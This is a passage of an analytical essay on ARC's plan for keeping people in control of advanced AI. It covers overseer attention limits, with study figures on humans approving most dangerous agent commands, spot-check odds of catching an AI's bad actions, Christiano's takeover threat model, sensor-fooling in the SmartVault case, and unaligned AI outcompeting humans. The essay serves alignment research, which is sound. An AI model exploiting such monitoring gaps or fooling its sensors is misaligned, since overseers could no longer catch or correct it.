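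#### Replies from other researchers

In the discussion of Dai's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah was most optimistic about the fifth route, though he said he was very uncertain. He expected careful overseers to consider the risk of their values drifting, since many people already do. He thought that if they told an AI that accepts correction about this concern, it would probably take care not to corrupt them. He saw deliberate manipulation mainly as a problem of incentives, which policy might address.

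Dai asked who those overseers would be. If the AI obeys ordinary users, they all need to be cautious. If it obeys the company that built it, the company gains enormous power, which could corrupt the company's judgment in other ways. He also pointed out that an AI in a fast-changing world might have to ask its overseer many questions, some of which could distort her values. Shah suggested that the AI could hold back the risky questions until it had helped people develop a theory of how values become corrupted. Dai thought that developing such a theory may be one of the hard philosophical problems that AI is bad at.

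They disagreed about whether AI would widen the gap between technological and philosophical progress. Shah thought the gap might shrink, because humans are barely capable of philosophy and AI may have more room to improve on them there, but he called this intuition fragile and probably wrong. Dai expected developers to put more effort into technical skills, since customers pay more for them. He returned to the question in 2026 in Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, an interview partly about whether the wisdom of AI systems must lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science.

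Another reader, William_S, asked whether people need the best possible answers or only ones good enough for a pretty good future. Dai agreed there is a significant chance that good enough answers won't be very hard to find, but he didn't want to rely on it. A reader called Shmi suggested that researchers may be able to make AI safe without first settling every philosophical question, just as the quantum theory of electromagnetism makes extremely precise predictions although, in Shmi's view, it is still mathematically inconsistent.

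These replies help ARC considerably because its main aim is to protect people and their resources, which may require little philosophy at first. They help less with irreversible choices, such as whether to mine the moon, because even a pretty good future might involve a serious wrong that nobody has recognized.

#### Problems that decision makers cannot see

Dai's *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (late 2025) argues that companies and governments are unlikely to deploy an AI while they can see and understand an unsolved problem, but may well do so if the problem is too obscure for them to notice. His companion list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, includes manipulation by AI and the possibility that power granted by AI will corrupt people's values. Many of the problems are philosophical, and he mentions one source of hope, that future AI advisers might come to understand them.

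ARC's reporter could give true and reassuring answers to every factual question about a plan even if the plan had a moral flaw that people had no words for. To find such flaws, people would need something more like the AI philosophers that Bentham's Bulldog describes, which would require more trust. People could keep these AIs separate from the AI that acts, have them only propose arguments, and use the reporter to check any factual claims in those arguments. These precautions would not stop a persuasive but mistaken moral argument.

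Dai thinks the world probably needs a breakthrough in metaphilosophy that shows the right way to reflect on values and is convincing enough that everyone comes to agree with it. He also thinks morality is largely a status game, and that people are reluctant to discuss this because admitting it lowers their status. No philosophical theory has ever won universal agreement, and ARC's proposal doesn't require it. Its delegates can keep disagreeing as long as they are safe and can still change their minds.

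In *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics*, Dai recalls that during a cryptography internship, his boss asked him to break a random number generator that someone in another department had invented. The inventor had rejected the standard advice to use an established algorithm that had survived many attempts to break it. Dai thinks people should be as wary of building important systems on their own theory of ethics as they should be of inventing their own cryptography.

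ARC follows this advice to some extent, since it doesn't program answers to moral questions into the AI. But ARC's rule of delegation is also a philosophical position, and philosophers have tested it much less rigorously than cryptographers test their algorithms. If people used the rule, a delegate who came to reject it could pass the decision to a person or machine that follows a different one, as long as she noticed the problem before the AI did something irreversible.

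## When decisions come faster than people can judge them

People take time to notice a problem, and an AI can act many times before anyone looks. In ARC's example, a person compares two versions of tomorrow, which suggests one unhurried choice a day. An AI that manages a household or a company's software may make thousands of choices a day. A person who had to judge each one would need to slow the AI to her own pace or stop judging carefully.

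### How much there is to read

During an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, about 1,200 of the company's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. The counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. One person spending 30 seconds on each item would need about 583 hours to read everything, or more than 14 weeks of full-time work. Five people would have had to work around the clock to keep up with the items as they arrived, at roughly one every six seconds.

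The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 extremely long records of individual agents' work. METR acknowledges that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The investigators were working after the event, when nothing depended on how fast they read.

The same pressure builds more slowly in ordinary office work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reads before they take effect. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after they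 started using AI, and accounted for company-wide trends using colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months.

The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many requests to review. The requests also got longer, from a median of 35 changed lines to 61.

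| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review in which a person wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| A person's approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| A review by an AI | 19% | 84% |

Most of the decline came from reviews with written comments. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three requests a month and roughly doubled the number they approved without comment.

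This did no visible damage. Developers reversed about the same share of changes as before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and outages, and that the review figures show a trend in one company but don't prove what caused it. A software team can also usually undo a bad change, whereas ARC's plan has to cover decisions that nobody can undo.

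### What people approve when the questions keep coming

Reviewers who fall behind may still believe they are checking. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests but reject 39 percent of whole plans the agent presents.

Inattention may not explain all of that gap, since most commands are harmless and a plan gives people more to disagree with. To test whether users were reading the requests, the company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, once in each session, replaced the command shown in a permission request with a clearly dangerous one. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. They caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands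 early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent, regardless of session length. The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding their review to the classifier would have raised the total to 943, an increase of about half a percentage point.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers were not risking their own code, so real users may be more careful. But many real users have stopped reviewing permission requests altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

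Overseers could save their attention by checking a random sample. If they examine a share *f* of an AI's actions and recognize every bad one they see, their chance of catching at least one of *k* bad actions is

*1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.*

People who checked 1 percent of actions would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of 100 bad ones. If they recognized bad actions only as often as the testers did, that chance would fall to about 13 percent. The chance of catching a single bad action is at most 1 percent, so spot checks can reveal repeated bad actions but will almost never stop one irreversible mistake.

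Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, expects that the less time people have to understand the decisions in a field, the more they will train AI by following its recommendations and rewarding good results. He also expects AI systems to do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, because decisions will come quickly and because people in a conflict often make it complicated on purpose. He doesn't consider this bad in itself, and it happens in his optimistic scenarios too. But people would have to trust all the monitors, and he worries that systems with similar training might fail at the same time.

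Judging by results also brings back the SmartVault problem, because the sensors may show a good result that never happened.

### Judgments collected in advance

ARC intended people to rate a sample of predicted outcomes, as in the SmartVault, rather than approve each action. A model trained on their ratings scores the rest. If ELK works, people also consider the reporter's answers when they rate outcomes. Christiano and colleagues note that developers could use the scores to train an AI beforehand or to choose between plans as needed.

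People can take their time judging even when the AI has to act quickly. If each rating takes ten minutes, 100 raters can produce 4,800 careful ratings in an eight-hour day, and the model can apply what it learns from them to any number of decisions that night.

The chain of delegates uses a different kind of stand-in, the AI's predictions of what Nora's later selves would say. The "human deliberation" in this part of the procedure is predicted: the AI estimates what next year's Nora would conclude if she thought the matter over, and it acts on that estimate today.

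Either stand-in can only be as good as its predictions, but errors in the first are easier to find. Developers can ask people to rate some new outcomes and compare those ratings with the model's. To check a prediction of how Nora will judge an outcome next year, they would have to wait a year, and by then the AI's action will have changed the circumstances in which she judges.

It also matters which judgments a model learns to predict. The 1,053 testers approved 86 percent of the dangerous commands, so a model that copied them perfectly would do the same. The overseers would have to collect judgments from people who had time and were paying attention, and accept that the model will often disagree with what those same people would choose when busy.

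Prediction errors matter more when the AI searches through many plans. Suppose Nora would actually give 70 out of 100 to each of 1,000 plans, and the AI's predictions of her scores have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest predicted score will then be about 86. With a million such plans, it will be about 94. Overestimating does no harm if the plans are equally good. But if the AI doesn't understand what Nora dislikes about a plan she would score at 60, and so overrates it by 40 points, that plan gets a predicted score of 100 and ranks above all the others.

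### How well models predict individuals

Researchers have begun to test whether language models can predict what a particular person will say. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024) describes simulations of 1,052 real people, built from interviews about their lives. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, a language model also added notes like those an economist or social psychologist might make, such as whether the person takes risks. The people and their simulations took the same tests, including the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of opinions and behavior.

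People don't always repeat their own answers, so the researchers measured the simulations against that standard:

*relative accuracy = the simulation's accuracy / the person's own accuracy in repeating her answers two weeks later.*

The result on the General Social Survey was 85 percent. For example, if a woman repeats 80 percent of her answers after two weeks, a simulation at that level matches about 68 percent of them. This was an impressive early result, but Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* cautions that current designs "must cover some distance before their use is reliable."

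Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) criticize this study on two grounds in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. First, its data are not public, so others can't check how far the interviews overlapped with the test questions and can't fully judge the result. Second, it calculated correlations across questions for each person. People share many preferences, such as liking holidays more than toothache, so a simulation of a generic person could score well on that measure. To find out whether a model captures what is distinctive about Nora, researchers have to take each question separately and test whether the model can predict which people will answer high and which low.

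Their own study did this on a large scale. They started with people who had each already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, preferences and background. They gave each person's answers to a language model to create a "digital twin," then invited the people back for 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes, such as how willing they were to share a particular article. In all, 1,784 people took part. Accuracy was 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and the twin's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833.

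| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 facts such as age, income and party | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All her answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is less impressive than it sounds, because random answers score 0.629. The hundreds of personal answers added only 0.002 to the accuracy the model achieved with 14 background facts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They improved the correlation, but only to 0.197, which is still weak. If answers roughly follow a bell curve, a twin with that correlation would correctly pick which of two people gives the higher answer about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing.

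Peng and colleagues describe five distortions. The twins are too much alike, lean on stereotypes, represent some groups better than others, have ideological biases, and are more rational than people. The first two would matter most to Nora, because an AI with these faults would predict what a typical woman of her age and income would say and report it as Nora's answer. Because of the last, an AI might overestimate how rational she is and predict that she will calmly weigh the case for mining a moon when she would be horrified.

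Researchers have also tried letting the model answer only when it is fairly sure. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), a twin answered survey questions for a person when it assigned more than 75 percent probability to its answer, and otherwise passed the question to her. It answered about 51 percent of the questions, with an average error of 0.97 on a 7-point scale. That would be about 0.84 on the measure that Peng and colleagues use, though the questions were different and the harder ones had gone to the humans. The method is sensible and Nora might well want it, but it only halves the number of questions she has to answer. At 30 seconds each, answering 49 percent of 70,000 questions would still take a person 285 hours.

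A single accuracy figure may also hide a lot. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compares four models, each given seven different selections of information about the person, on a 44-question personality test. It measures accuracy and also checks whether the twins' answers group into the same traits as people's answers do. A twin could get most single answers nearly right and still fail that check if it was wrong about which attitudes go together. That would be a serious problem for ARC, because an AI that has to guess what Nora thinks about something new must reason from what she thinks about other things.

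These results come from particular language models given a few hours of data about each person. ARC imagines a far more capable AI that may have watched Nora for years. That AI would presumably do better, but the twin studies give no reason to assume so, since more data about a person helped little.

### Conclusions that nobody has reached yet

Survey answers are the easy case because the person already has an opinion or can form one on the spot, and researchers can ask her and see whether the model was right. Many other people have written down similar opinions, so the model has had plenty of examples to learn from.

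None of this applies to what Nora will believe after ten years of thinking about shrimp. Her conclusion will depend on books she hasn't read and arguments she hasn't heard, some of which nobody has made yet. At the deliberative poll in Dallas, Democrats' support for a newborns' savings bond fell by 41 points over one weekend. A model that had every participant's opinions on Thursday and predicted they would stay the same would have missed that change.

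A deliberative poll would be a good test. Before the discussions start, researchers could give a model the briefing materials and each participant's first answers, and have it predict the final answers. They could then compare its errors with the errors from assuming that nobody changes their mind. Success would show that a model can anticipate the results of a weekend's reflection on familiar political questions, but it would be weaker evidence that a model can do the same for decades of reflection on unfamiliar ones.

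A model may also have to work through an argument to predict where it will lead someone. An AI that could say what Nora will think about shrimp in ten years would need to find the considerations that will eventually convince her, and by then it would have done much of her moral thinking for her. ARC would then be relying largely on the AI's moral thinking, even though it doesn't ask the AI for value judgments. If the AI gets the answer wrong, no one can correct it by asking Nora, because she won't have finished thinking about it for another ten years.

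### Where a rough prediction is enough

Christiano and colleagues largely agree about the limits but reply that rough predictions are enough, like the prediction that people will be unhappy if they end up without power. They think good results require an AI that is as smart as any unaligned AI, meets a minimum standard in reasoning about people, and honestly answers questions about the futures it predicts.

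The twin studies support this claim better than they support the idea of predicting Nora in particular. About 88 percent of the total gain in accuracy over random answers was present before the model was given any information about the person. Models seem to be much better at predicting what people have in common than what distinguishes them, and not wanting to lose all control over one's life is among the most common attitudes. However, the predictions of what people have in common were still far from perfect. Peng and colleagues calculate that the average of all the twins' answers estimated the human average about as well as asking ten people would.

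Nora's three plans illustrate how useful a rough prediction can be. She gave plan A a score of 100, plan B 90 and the suspicious plan C 0. Suppose the AI has to predict these scores and its errors are random and independent.

| Typical error (standard deviation) | Chance of ranking B above A | Chance of ranking C above A |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 8% | Practically none |
| 10 points | 24% | Practically none |
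| 20 points | 36% | About 1 in 5,000 |

Even the worst of these predictors nearly always avoids the disaster. It often confuses A and B, but each such mistake loses Nora only 10 points. The strength of ARC's reply is that errors on hard predictions often do little harm.

Speed weakens the reply, because even rare errors happen often when an AI makes enough decisions. OpenAI's agents produced about 14,000 messages and files a day. An AI that made 14,000 choices a day between plans like A and C, with a typical error of 20 points, would pick C about three times a day. Real errors are also unlikely to be random. A predictor that is wrong about something to do with people will make the same mistake every time the subject comes up.

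The AI could reduce both dangers by bringing Nora the decisions that are hardest to reverse and those where it is least sure of her answer. The list would have to be short because the testers' attention declined so quickly, but 20 questions a day might be manageable. Whether an action can be undone is mostly a factual matter, so the reporter could help draw up the list.

Whether people will object to being disempowered is also easier to predict in some cases than in others. Nora would certainly object if an AI emptied her bank account. But suppose the AI makes 10,000 small choices a day on her behalf, and she would have approved nearly all of them. She still owns everything and can overrule any choice she hears about, but she hears about very few. Some people would call that good service, and others would say they had lost control of their lives. An AI with only a rough idea of what people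 are like can't tell which view Nora would take, so it would have to ask her.

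## When the world changes faster than people can settle what they want

Asking Nora for a decision works only if she understands the question. If technology changes her surroundings quickly enough, her AI may ask her about something nobody had heard of a few days earlier. Asking her fewer questions wouldn't help much, because a single question about a wholly new kind of thing can take years to think through.

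Mark Xu had this difficulty in mind when he told readers of ARC's report that narrow questions should still have clear answers however strange the world becomes. He hoped to use such questions to train AI systems to give people "a locally understandable environment in which to deliberate". Nora's home, food and friends would stay familiar, whatever machines were building elsewhere. Her AI would look after her interests while she took her time deciding what she wanted.

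This works only if her AI can keep up with rivals that don't have to wait, and if the choices she is thinking about are still open when she finishes.

### The symmetry argument

Christiano's argument that her AI could keep up depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that people can match any plan an unaligned AI uses to gain influence. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), he imagines that unaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control 99 percent. One might then hope that at least 99 percent of the universe's resources would go to things people like.

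Jessica Taylor had argued for this conclusion by analyzing games in which the players' shares always add up to one. Let the humans divide into 99 groups, each as good at acquiring influence as the AI. The 100 players are then interchangeable, so by symmetry

*each player's expected share = 1/100, and the humans' expected share = 99 × 1/100 = 99%.*

The argument still works if the same plans gain influence both for an AI that wants paperclips and for humans who may not know what they want yet.

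In game theory, "strategy stealing" means using a strategy that the other player could have used. Christiano imagines the humans' AI finding plans with the same procedure its rival uses, rather than watching the rival and copying it. The rival therefore could not protect a plan by keeping it secret.

Equal skill is a strong condition, and small differences matter more in a fast world. Suppose the humans' resources grow by only 0.9 of a doubling each time the AI's resources double. After the AI has doubled its resources *n* times, the humans have

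*99 / 2^(0.1 × n)*

times as much as the AI. They fall level with it after about 66 doublings.

| Time the AI needs to double its resources | Time until the humans hold only half |
|---|---|
| 25 years | About 1,660 years |
| 1 year | About 66 years |
| 1 month | About 5.5 years |

At the growth rates people are used to, they would have many centuries to notice and correct a 10 percent handicap. If resources doubled every month, they could lose half of everything in less than a decade. Growth would probably run into physical limits before then, so these figures only illustrate the effect of speed.

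### What slows down people who haven't decided

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and he finds a failure to align AI at all the most salient. In a comment on the list, Lukas Finnveden sorted the failures into groups. Several of them would hurt people who are still deliberating more than they would hurt an AI with a fixed goal.

Flexible influence is useless if nobody is left alive to decide how to use it. The humans' AI must therefore spend part of its resources on clean air, food and defenses against disease. A rival AI that maximizes paperclips can spend everything on growth, because it could pursue its goal after everyone had died. It could also threaten to destroy what the humans need and demand concessions.

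People also want contact with the rest of the world without going insane from it. Unless Nora's AI cuts her off completely, values that are easy to argue for may spread faster than values that are hard to explain. People also care about things other than influence over the distant future, such as having a good dinner tonight.

Christiano thought this last handicap was limited. People who care less about the long term will have less influence over it, which may give unaligned AI a one-time advantage, but he didn't expect any further effect on the competition. Wei Dai found this too glib. He argued that people might, on reflection, wish they had cared much more about the long term, and that even a one-time advantage for unaligned AI could make them lose much of the universe's potential value. Christiano replied that he does worry about people failing to understand or care about the distant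 future and, for example, handing their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

### An AI with no aims of its own

Dai also questioned whether an AI that waits for instructions can use its rival's method. The rival starts with a final goal and plans backward from it. Nora's AI can't do the same, at least not literally, because she hasn't settled on a final goal and the AI tries to respect what she wants in the meantime.

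Christiano answered that her AI would look for a plan that is good for her. If it understood nothing about her, it could still look for a plan useful for many different long-term goals. By "short-term preferences" he meant something closer to "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of it" than to "start a car company". One natural plan is to get into a good position and ask her later what to do with it.

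Dai then asked what happens if Nora fails to see the value of some resource, such as a reputation, a strategic location or a technology that takes a long time to develop. He compared her situation to playing chess against a superhuman AI. She may know that her opponent is getting the better position, but knowing this doesn't help her find a good move. She would have to let an AI of her own choose every move, playing directly to win and ignoring any preferences she has about how to win. Christiano thought that if Nora and her AI both understood this argument, she would want the AI to gather whatever resources its rivals found most useful.

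The chess comparison seems right about an AI that needs Nora's approval for each move, but less so about one that has a general instruction to gain influence. Chess has a clear aim. Without one, "keep as many options open as you can" might serve as a rough substitute, but it works less well when resources useful for one goal are useless for another. An AI could turn a forest into computer chips, which would help with many goals, but not if Nora later decided she wanted the forest.

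Dai had also raised a more general version of this case, in which the rival uses up things that matter for human goals, the humans' AI does the same to keep pace, and people find out too late what they wanted. He withdrew the objection because Christiano had described the approach as temporary. People would replace it with something better, perhaps within 1,000 years, before using most of the universe's resources. That is a good answer for resources in distant galaxies, but a forest on Earth might be used up before the approach is replaced.

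### Competing and thinking separately

In 2021 Christiano described a broader aim called decoupling deliberation from competition. Deliberation is how people work out what they want and settle their disagreements. He uses "competition" for activities such as making money, running political campaigns, advertising and fighting wars. Competition rewards winning, and it pushes people to delegate to whichever AI is available first and to adopt whatever ideas spread best. He expects competition to speed up as AI systems take over more of it, and he fears that deliberation will go wrong as a result.

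In Christiano's example, Alice and Bob could agree to stop competing until they have worked out what they want. That is a lot to ask, since they would have to halt both fighting and any economic development that might later give one of them an advantage. Christiano suggests that they could instead let aligned AI systems earn money, fight if necessary and keep them safe. Once Alice and Bob know what they want, they tell their AI systems how to use what the systems have gained. Ideally, the outcome of the contest would not affect what either of them comes to believe.

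Christiano admits that the separation can't be complete. Alice and Bob need to talk, because each knows things the other doesn't and they have to live with each other's conclusions. But every conversation gives Bob a chance to manipulate Alice, and each has a reason to become smarter quickly to out-argue the other. They could think separately for a long time, though one of them might turn hostile in the meantime. A reader added that small groups whose members trust each other might deliberate well and then find that nobody outside believes them.

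Rapid change also makes bargaining harder. Early on, neither Alice nor Bob knows who will end up with more power, so both have reason to promise to treat the other decently. If they talk at a comfortable human pace while their AI systems compete at full speed, Bob may be far ahead before they finish and have much less reason to promise anything. Christiano suggests that they could quickly make a minimal agreement to divide resources later, based on a prediction of what they would have agreed to if they had never learned who won, though he calls such ideas weird.

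Another reader doubted that people could stay out of the contest for long. In a strange enough situation, Nora may not have decided what she wants her AI to do, so the AI has to ask her to think about what it was supposed to shield her from. The contest keeps producing such situations because an opponent gains an advantage by doing the unexpected. The reader imagined that the humans would soon feel overwhelmed.

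Xu's local environment is a partial answer, since Nora can leave most surprises to her AI as long as it is only defending her home and savings. But she can't leave everything to it. If a rival offers a treaty trading all claims to the Moon for safety on Earth, someone has to decide whether to accept, and the offer may expire within days.

### Ten years or less

Christiano pictures many people continuing to live recognizable lives, thinking and talking, raising children, and changing themselves slowly. Technology would make them less hungry and less often sick, but they wouldn't have to understand everything it does elsewhere. He thinks human history would continue mainly through these people, and that they would eventually decide what happens in the rest of the universe.

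A reader asked how this fits with colonizing space. Competition favors setting out as early as possible, and biological humans think so slowly that the first ships might leave before people settle what they want. Christiano agreed that biological deliberation would have to come late by the standards of fast AI systems. He had imagined it taking ten or more years, perhaps a generation, but conceded that this "might just not be realistic". His best guess, which he thought not very likely to be right, was that people would reach their conclusions at different times over years or decades, protected by agreements that AI systems had quickly made beforehand.

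He was less worried about how much humanity as a whole would lose from delay, which he estimated at about a billionth of the total value per year. The figure could be this low if people can use the universe's resources for billions of years, because starting a year late would then waste only about one year in a billion.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a number in 2003 that sounds very different. He supposed that about 10 billion people could live around an average star, which would allow 10²³ people in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. At ordinary human lifespans, each second of delay would then cost more than 10 trillion potential lives. But a vast number of lives can still be a tiny fraction of all the lives there could be, so the two estimates don't conflict. If a year of delay costs a billionth of the total, improving the expected outcome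 by a single percentage point would justify

*0.01 / 0.000000001 = 10 million years of delay.*

Waiting a decade loses very little if everyone does it, but someone who waits alone can lose nearly all of their share. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal resources and both stop gathering more for ten years. Together they lose about one part in 100 million. If only Alice stops and Bob's resources double every year, he ends up with 1,024 times as much as she has, and her share falls from 50 percent to about 0.1 percent. The main obstacle to slow deliberation is therefore the lack of an agreement that would stop people who wait from losing to people who don't.

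### How much people might lose by deliberating badly

More time to deliberate helps only if people use it well. In the discussion of decoupling, Dai asked Christiano what fraction of the future's potential value people would lose by failing to deliberate correctly. For instance, they might never abandon a bad idea, or they might fall for one and have their AI systems make it permanent. Dai's estimate was "easily >50%".

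Christiano guessed about 10 percent for "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10 percent for hard ones. He thought competition might prevent half of the easy failures, because people with foolish views tend to lose out to people with better ones. Removing that discipline somewhat frightens him, but he still favors decoupling on balance. If Bob's community reasons badly, it may never have to notice as long as its AI systems keep it rich and safe.

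Dai thought competition might have done far more than correct a few mistakes. In his account, modern standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely because societies that adopted them won wars or lived better. He expected societies to backslide or drift without such pressure. He compared beliefs to clothes, which people wear partly to show what kind of person they are, so fashions change for no good reason. Standards for judging evidence could drift in the same way.

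Christiano saw little evidence for permanent backsliding of that kind. He thought many of the scenarios in which societies go badly backward involve threats of violence or insecure property, which decoupling is supposed to prevent. Dai accepted that he had no direct evidence about permanent decline, since nobody can observe the far future, but he thought current public debate was deteriorating severely. He also asked what mechanism would make people "snap out of" their errors.

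Neither estimate comes from data, and the gap between them depends mostly on how often people recover from mistakes once nothing punishes them. As with errors in the chain of delegates, a modest recovery rate would prevent most of the loss if people have long enough, but locking in a belief prevents recovery. The two men's views on lock-in differ less than their estimates do, because Christiano thinks the ability to lock in a poor view causes most of his first 10 percent. Even with his lower estimate, he rated bad deliberation about as important as AI alignment and guessed that it received between a tenth and a hundredth of the investment.

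A commenter in a related discussion estimated that we would lose a further 1 to 2 percent of the future's value if AI sped up new problems more than philosophy and the gap between them roughly doubled. The commenter described the numbers as "very made up".

### Choices that can't wait

ARC's arrangement works best for decisions that people can put off. Some decisions may arrive early and be hard to undo.

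#### Dividing space

People can postpone deciding what to do with another galaxy, but they may soon have to decide who is allowed to set out for it. Settlers who travel far enough could never again exchange messages with the people they left behind, so neither group could learn from the other's later conclusions.

Finnveden is fairly optimistic. He expects travel between stars to be slow and difficult enough that, if people solve alignment, very smart AI systems will probably have plenty of time to find safeguards first. He mentions the possibility of sending AI monitors with the settlers to prevent certain actions.

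Events inside the solar system could move much faster. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a forum post, considers a billion-kilogram colony of self-replicating machines. To take Mercury apart, the colony would have to grow by a factor of 10¹⁴. That is about 47 doublings, which would take just under four years at one doubling a month. This estimate leaves out limits such as how fast the machines could shed heat, but even growth ten times slower would be fast compared with the history of territorial treaties.

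Caleb, a philosopher and AI governance researcher, would not start such projects yet. In *The Case Against The Stars* (2026), he argues against any effectively irreversible colonization of space until someone demonstrates robust safeguards against suffering. He would rule out self-copying probes, independent colonies that can expand further, and probes that carry microbes to seed life around other stars.

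A reader of *The most important thing we'll ever do*, a blog post that draws on Forethought's reports, objected that there is no hurry, because space exploration won't happen soon and moral values will adapt as society develops. Values probably will adapt, but if the fastest settlers take most of the resources, their values will be the ones that spread, and everyone else's may have little effect.

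People might settle ownership in advance by dividing space and promising never to fight over it. Christiano doubts that they could understand the situation well enough to agree directly on a fair division. He finds it easier to imagine them agreeing on a process for deciding later, flexible enough to handle surprises. Agreeing on a process requires much less moral insight than agreeing on a final division, but people would still have to decide who takes part.

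#### The standing of digital minds

ARC would like wiser people to decide whether programs can have experiences that matter morally. But the owners of an AI economy would have to act on some answer every day, because they have to decide which programs to run and how to treat them. ELK can't settle the question, because it isn't a narrow one.

One of Dai's additions to Christiano's list shows how the contest makes waiting harder. The best way to gain resources might be to run large numbers of programs that suffer. An unaligned AI would have no objection to this. Nora's AI could either run them too, which might later horrify her, or refuse and fall behind. Dai also suggested that a rival might deliberately choose such a method so that humans couldn't follow, though Christiano wasn't sure this was possible.

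Keeping options open may also do nothing for digital minds. According to a passage quoted in *The expected value of the long term future*, not everyone benefits from open options, and those who suffer are especially unlikely to. If people's descendants are selfish and find it useful to let powerless beings suffer, leaving the decision to those descendants does not help the beings who suffer. Digital minds could be mistreated throughout ten years of careful human thought.

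#### Binding commitments

AI may make it possible to enforce a commitment forever. A government could order its AI systems to enforce a constitution and ignore any later request to change it. A parent could leave money to descendants on condition that they never give up the family's religion, and an AI that runs indefinitely could check whether they comply.

Christiano is inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment, and admits that this is paternalistic. He thinks totalitarian rule, which people often connect with the danger of such commitments, accounts for only a small part of it. Free people may also bind themselves to a poor idea because they are sure of it at the time. The rules would have to come before the technology is in wide use, since people who have already bound themselves may be unable to accept a restriction.

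The rule would also need exceptions. Alice and Bob can wait safely only if each can trust the other not to race ahead, and a promise enforced by AI systems might be the best way to secure that trust. The rule would have to allow commitments that protect later deliberation and forbid those that end it. A permanent ban on attacking one's neighbors seems to protect deliberation, but a permanent ban on colonizing space is harder to classify.

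### Slowing the world down

One remedy is to delay the changes until people are ready, as in the "long reflection" that the philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophes that could end its future. It would then take as long as it needed to work out what kind of future is best, and avoid irreversible choices until it had some confidence in the answer. Christiano's decoupling lets the contest continue in the background, whereas the long reflection requires everyone to avoid doing anything that would decide the contest.

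The economist Robin Hanson criticized the idea in 2021. Small changes in how people live and work add up over a few decades to changes that are impractical to reverse. He argued that preventing them would require a strong world government to regulate much of ordinary life for a very long time. Such a government might also be slow to give up its power, and it could easily bias the reflection it was supposed to protect.

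Hanson's objection is a serious problem for a period of reflection that forbids all irreversible change, but less of a problem for a narrow agreement, such as a ban on self-copying machines beyond Earth's orbit. Inspectors could check compliance with such a ban without supervising anyone's daily life, although people would still change in ordinary ways while it was in force.

Slowing AI might help with every early decision. A commenter describes an AI pause as Dai's "plan A". A drawback is that a pause would shift the balance of power. A country that leads in AI would lose part of its advantage, and countries with large armies or populations might gain. Partly for this reason, Christiano expects conflict between people who would rather pause and people who would rather decouple.

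In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, to gain an extra year or two. That is far less than a long reflection, and at most a fifth of the decade Christiano had in mind. In two years, people could hold many weekend deliberative polls like the one in Dallas and use them to agree on temporary rules about space or digital minds, but few would expect to settle the moral questions themselves.

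### Thinking faster

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, considers how AI might compress a century of technological progress into a decade. At that rate, a government would face about fifty years' worth of inventions in a five-year term. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn against leaving every resulting problem for advanced AI to solve later, because some problems will arrive, or become much harder to fix, before that AI is available.

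AI could speed up parts of deliberation, for example by finding which facts two people disagree about, but people would still need nearly as much time to talk a view over and sleep on it before it became their own. Such tools would also give whoever controls them more influence over what people conclude.

Much greater speed would require running human minds, or close simulations of them, on computers. At a hundred times normal speed, ten years of thought would take about five weeks. Christiano can imagine people eventually continuing their story inside a "homey simulation", but he wouldn't expect to do so until everyone was ready, many years after it first became possible. Speeding up thought this way wouldn't avoid the problem of digital minds, since people would have to decide whether a simulation of Nora has experiences, and whether she has any right to speak for the original, before they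 could rely on her conclusions.

An AI could also meet a deadline by predicting what people would eventually say they want and acting on that. This is even faster, but how well it works depends on how accurate the prediction is.

### Decisions that expire

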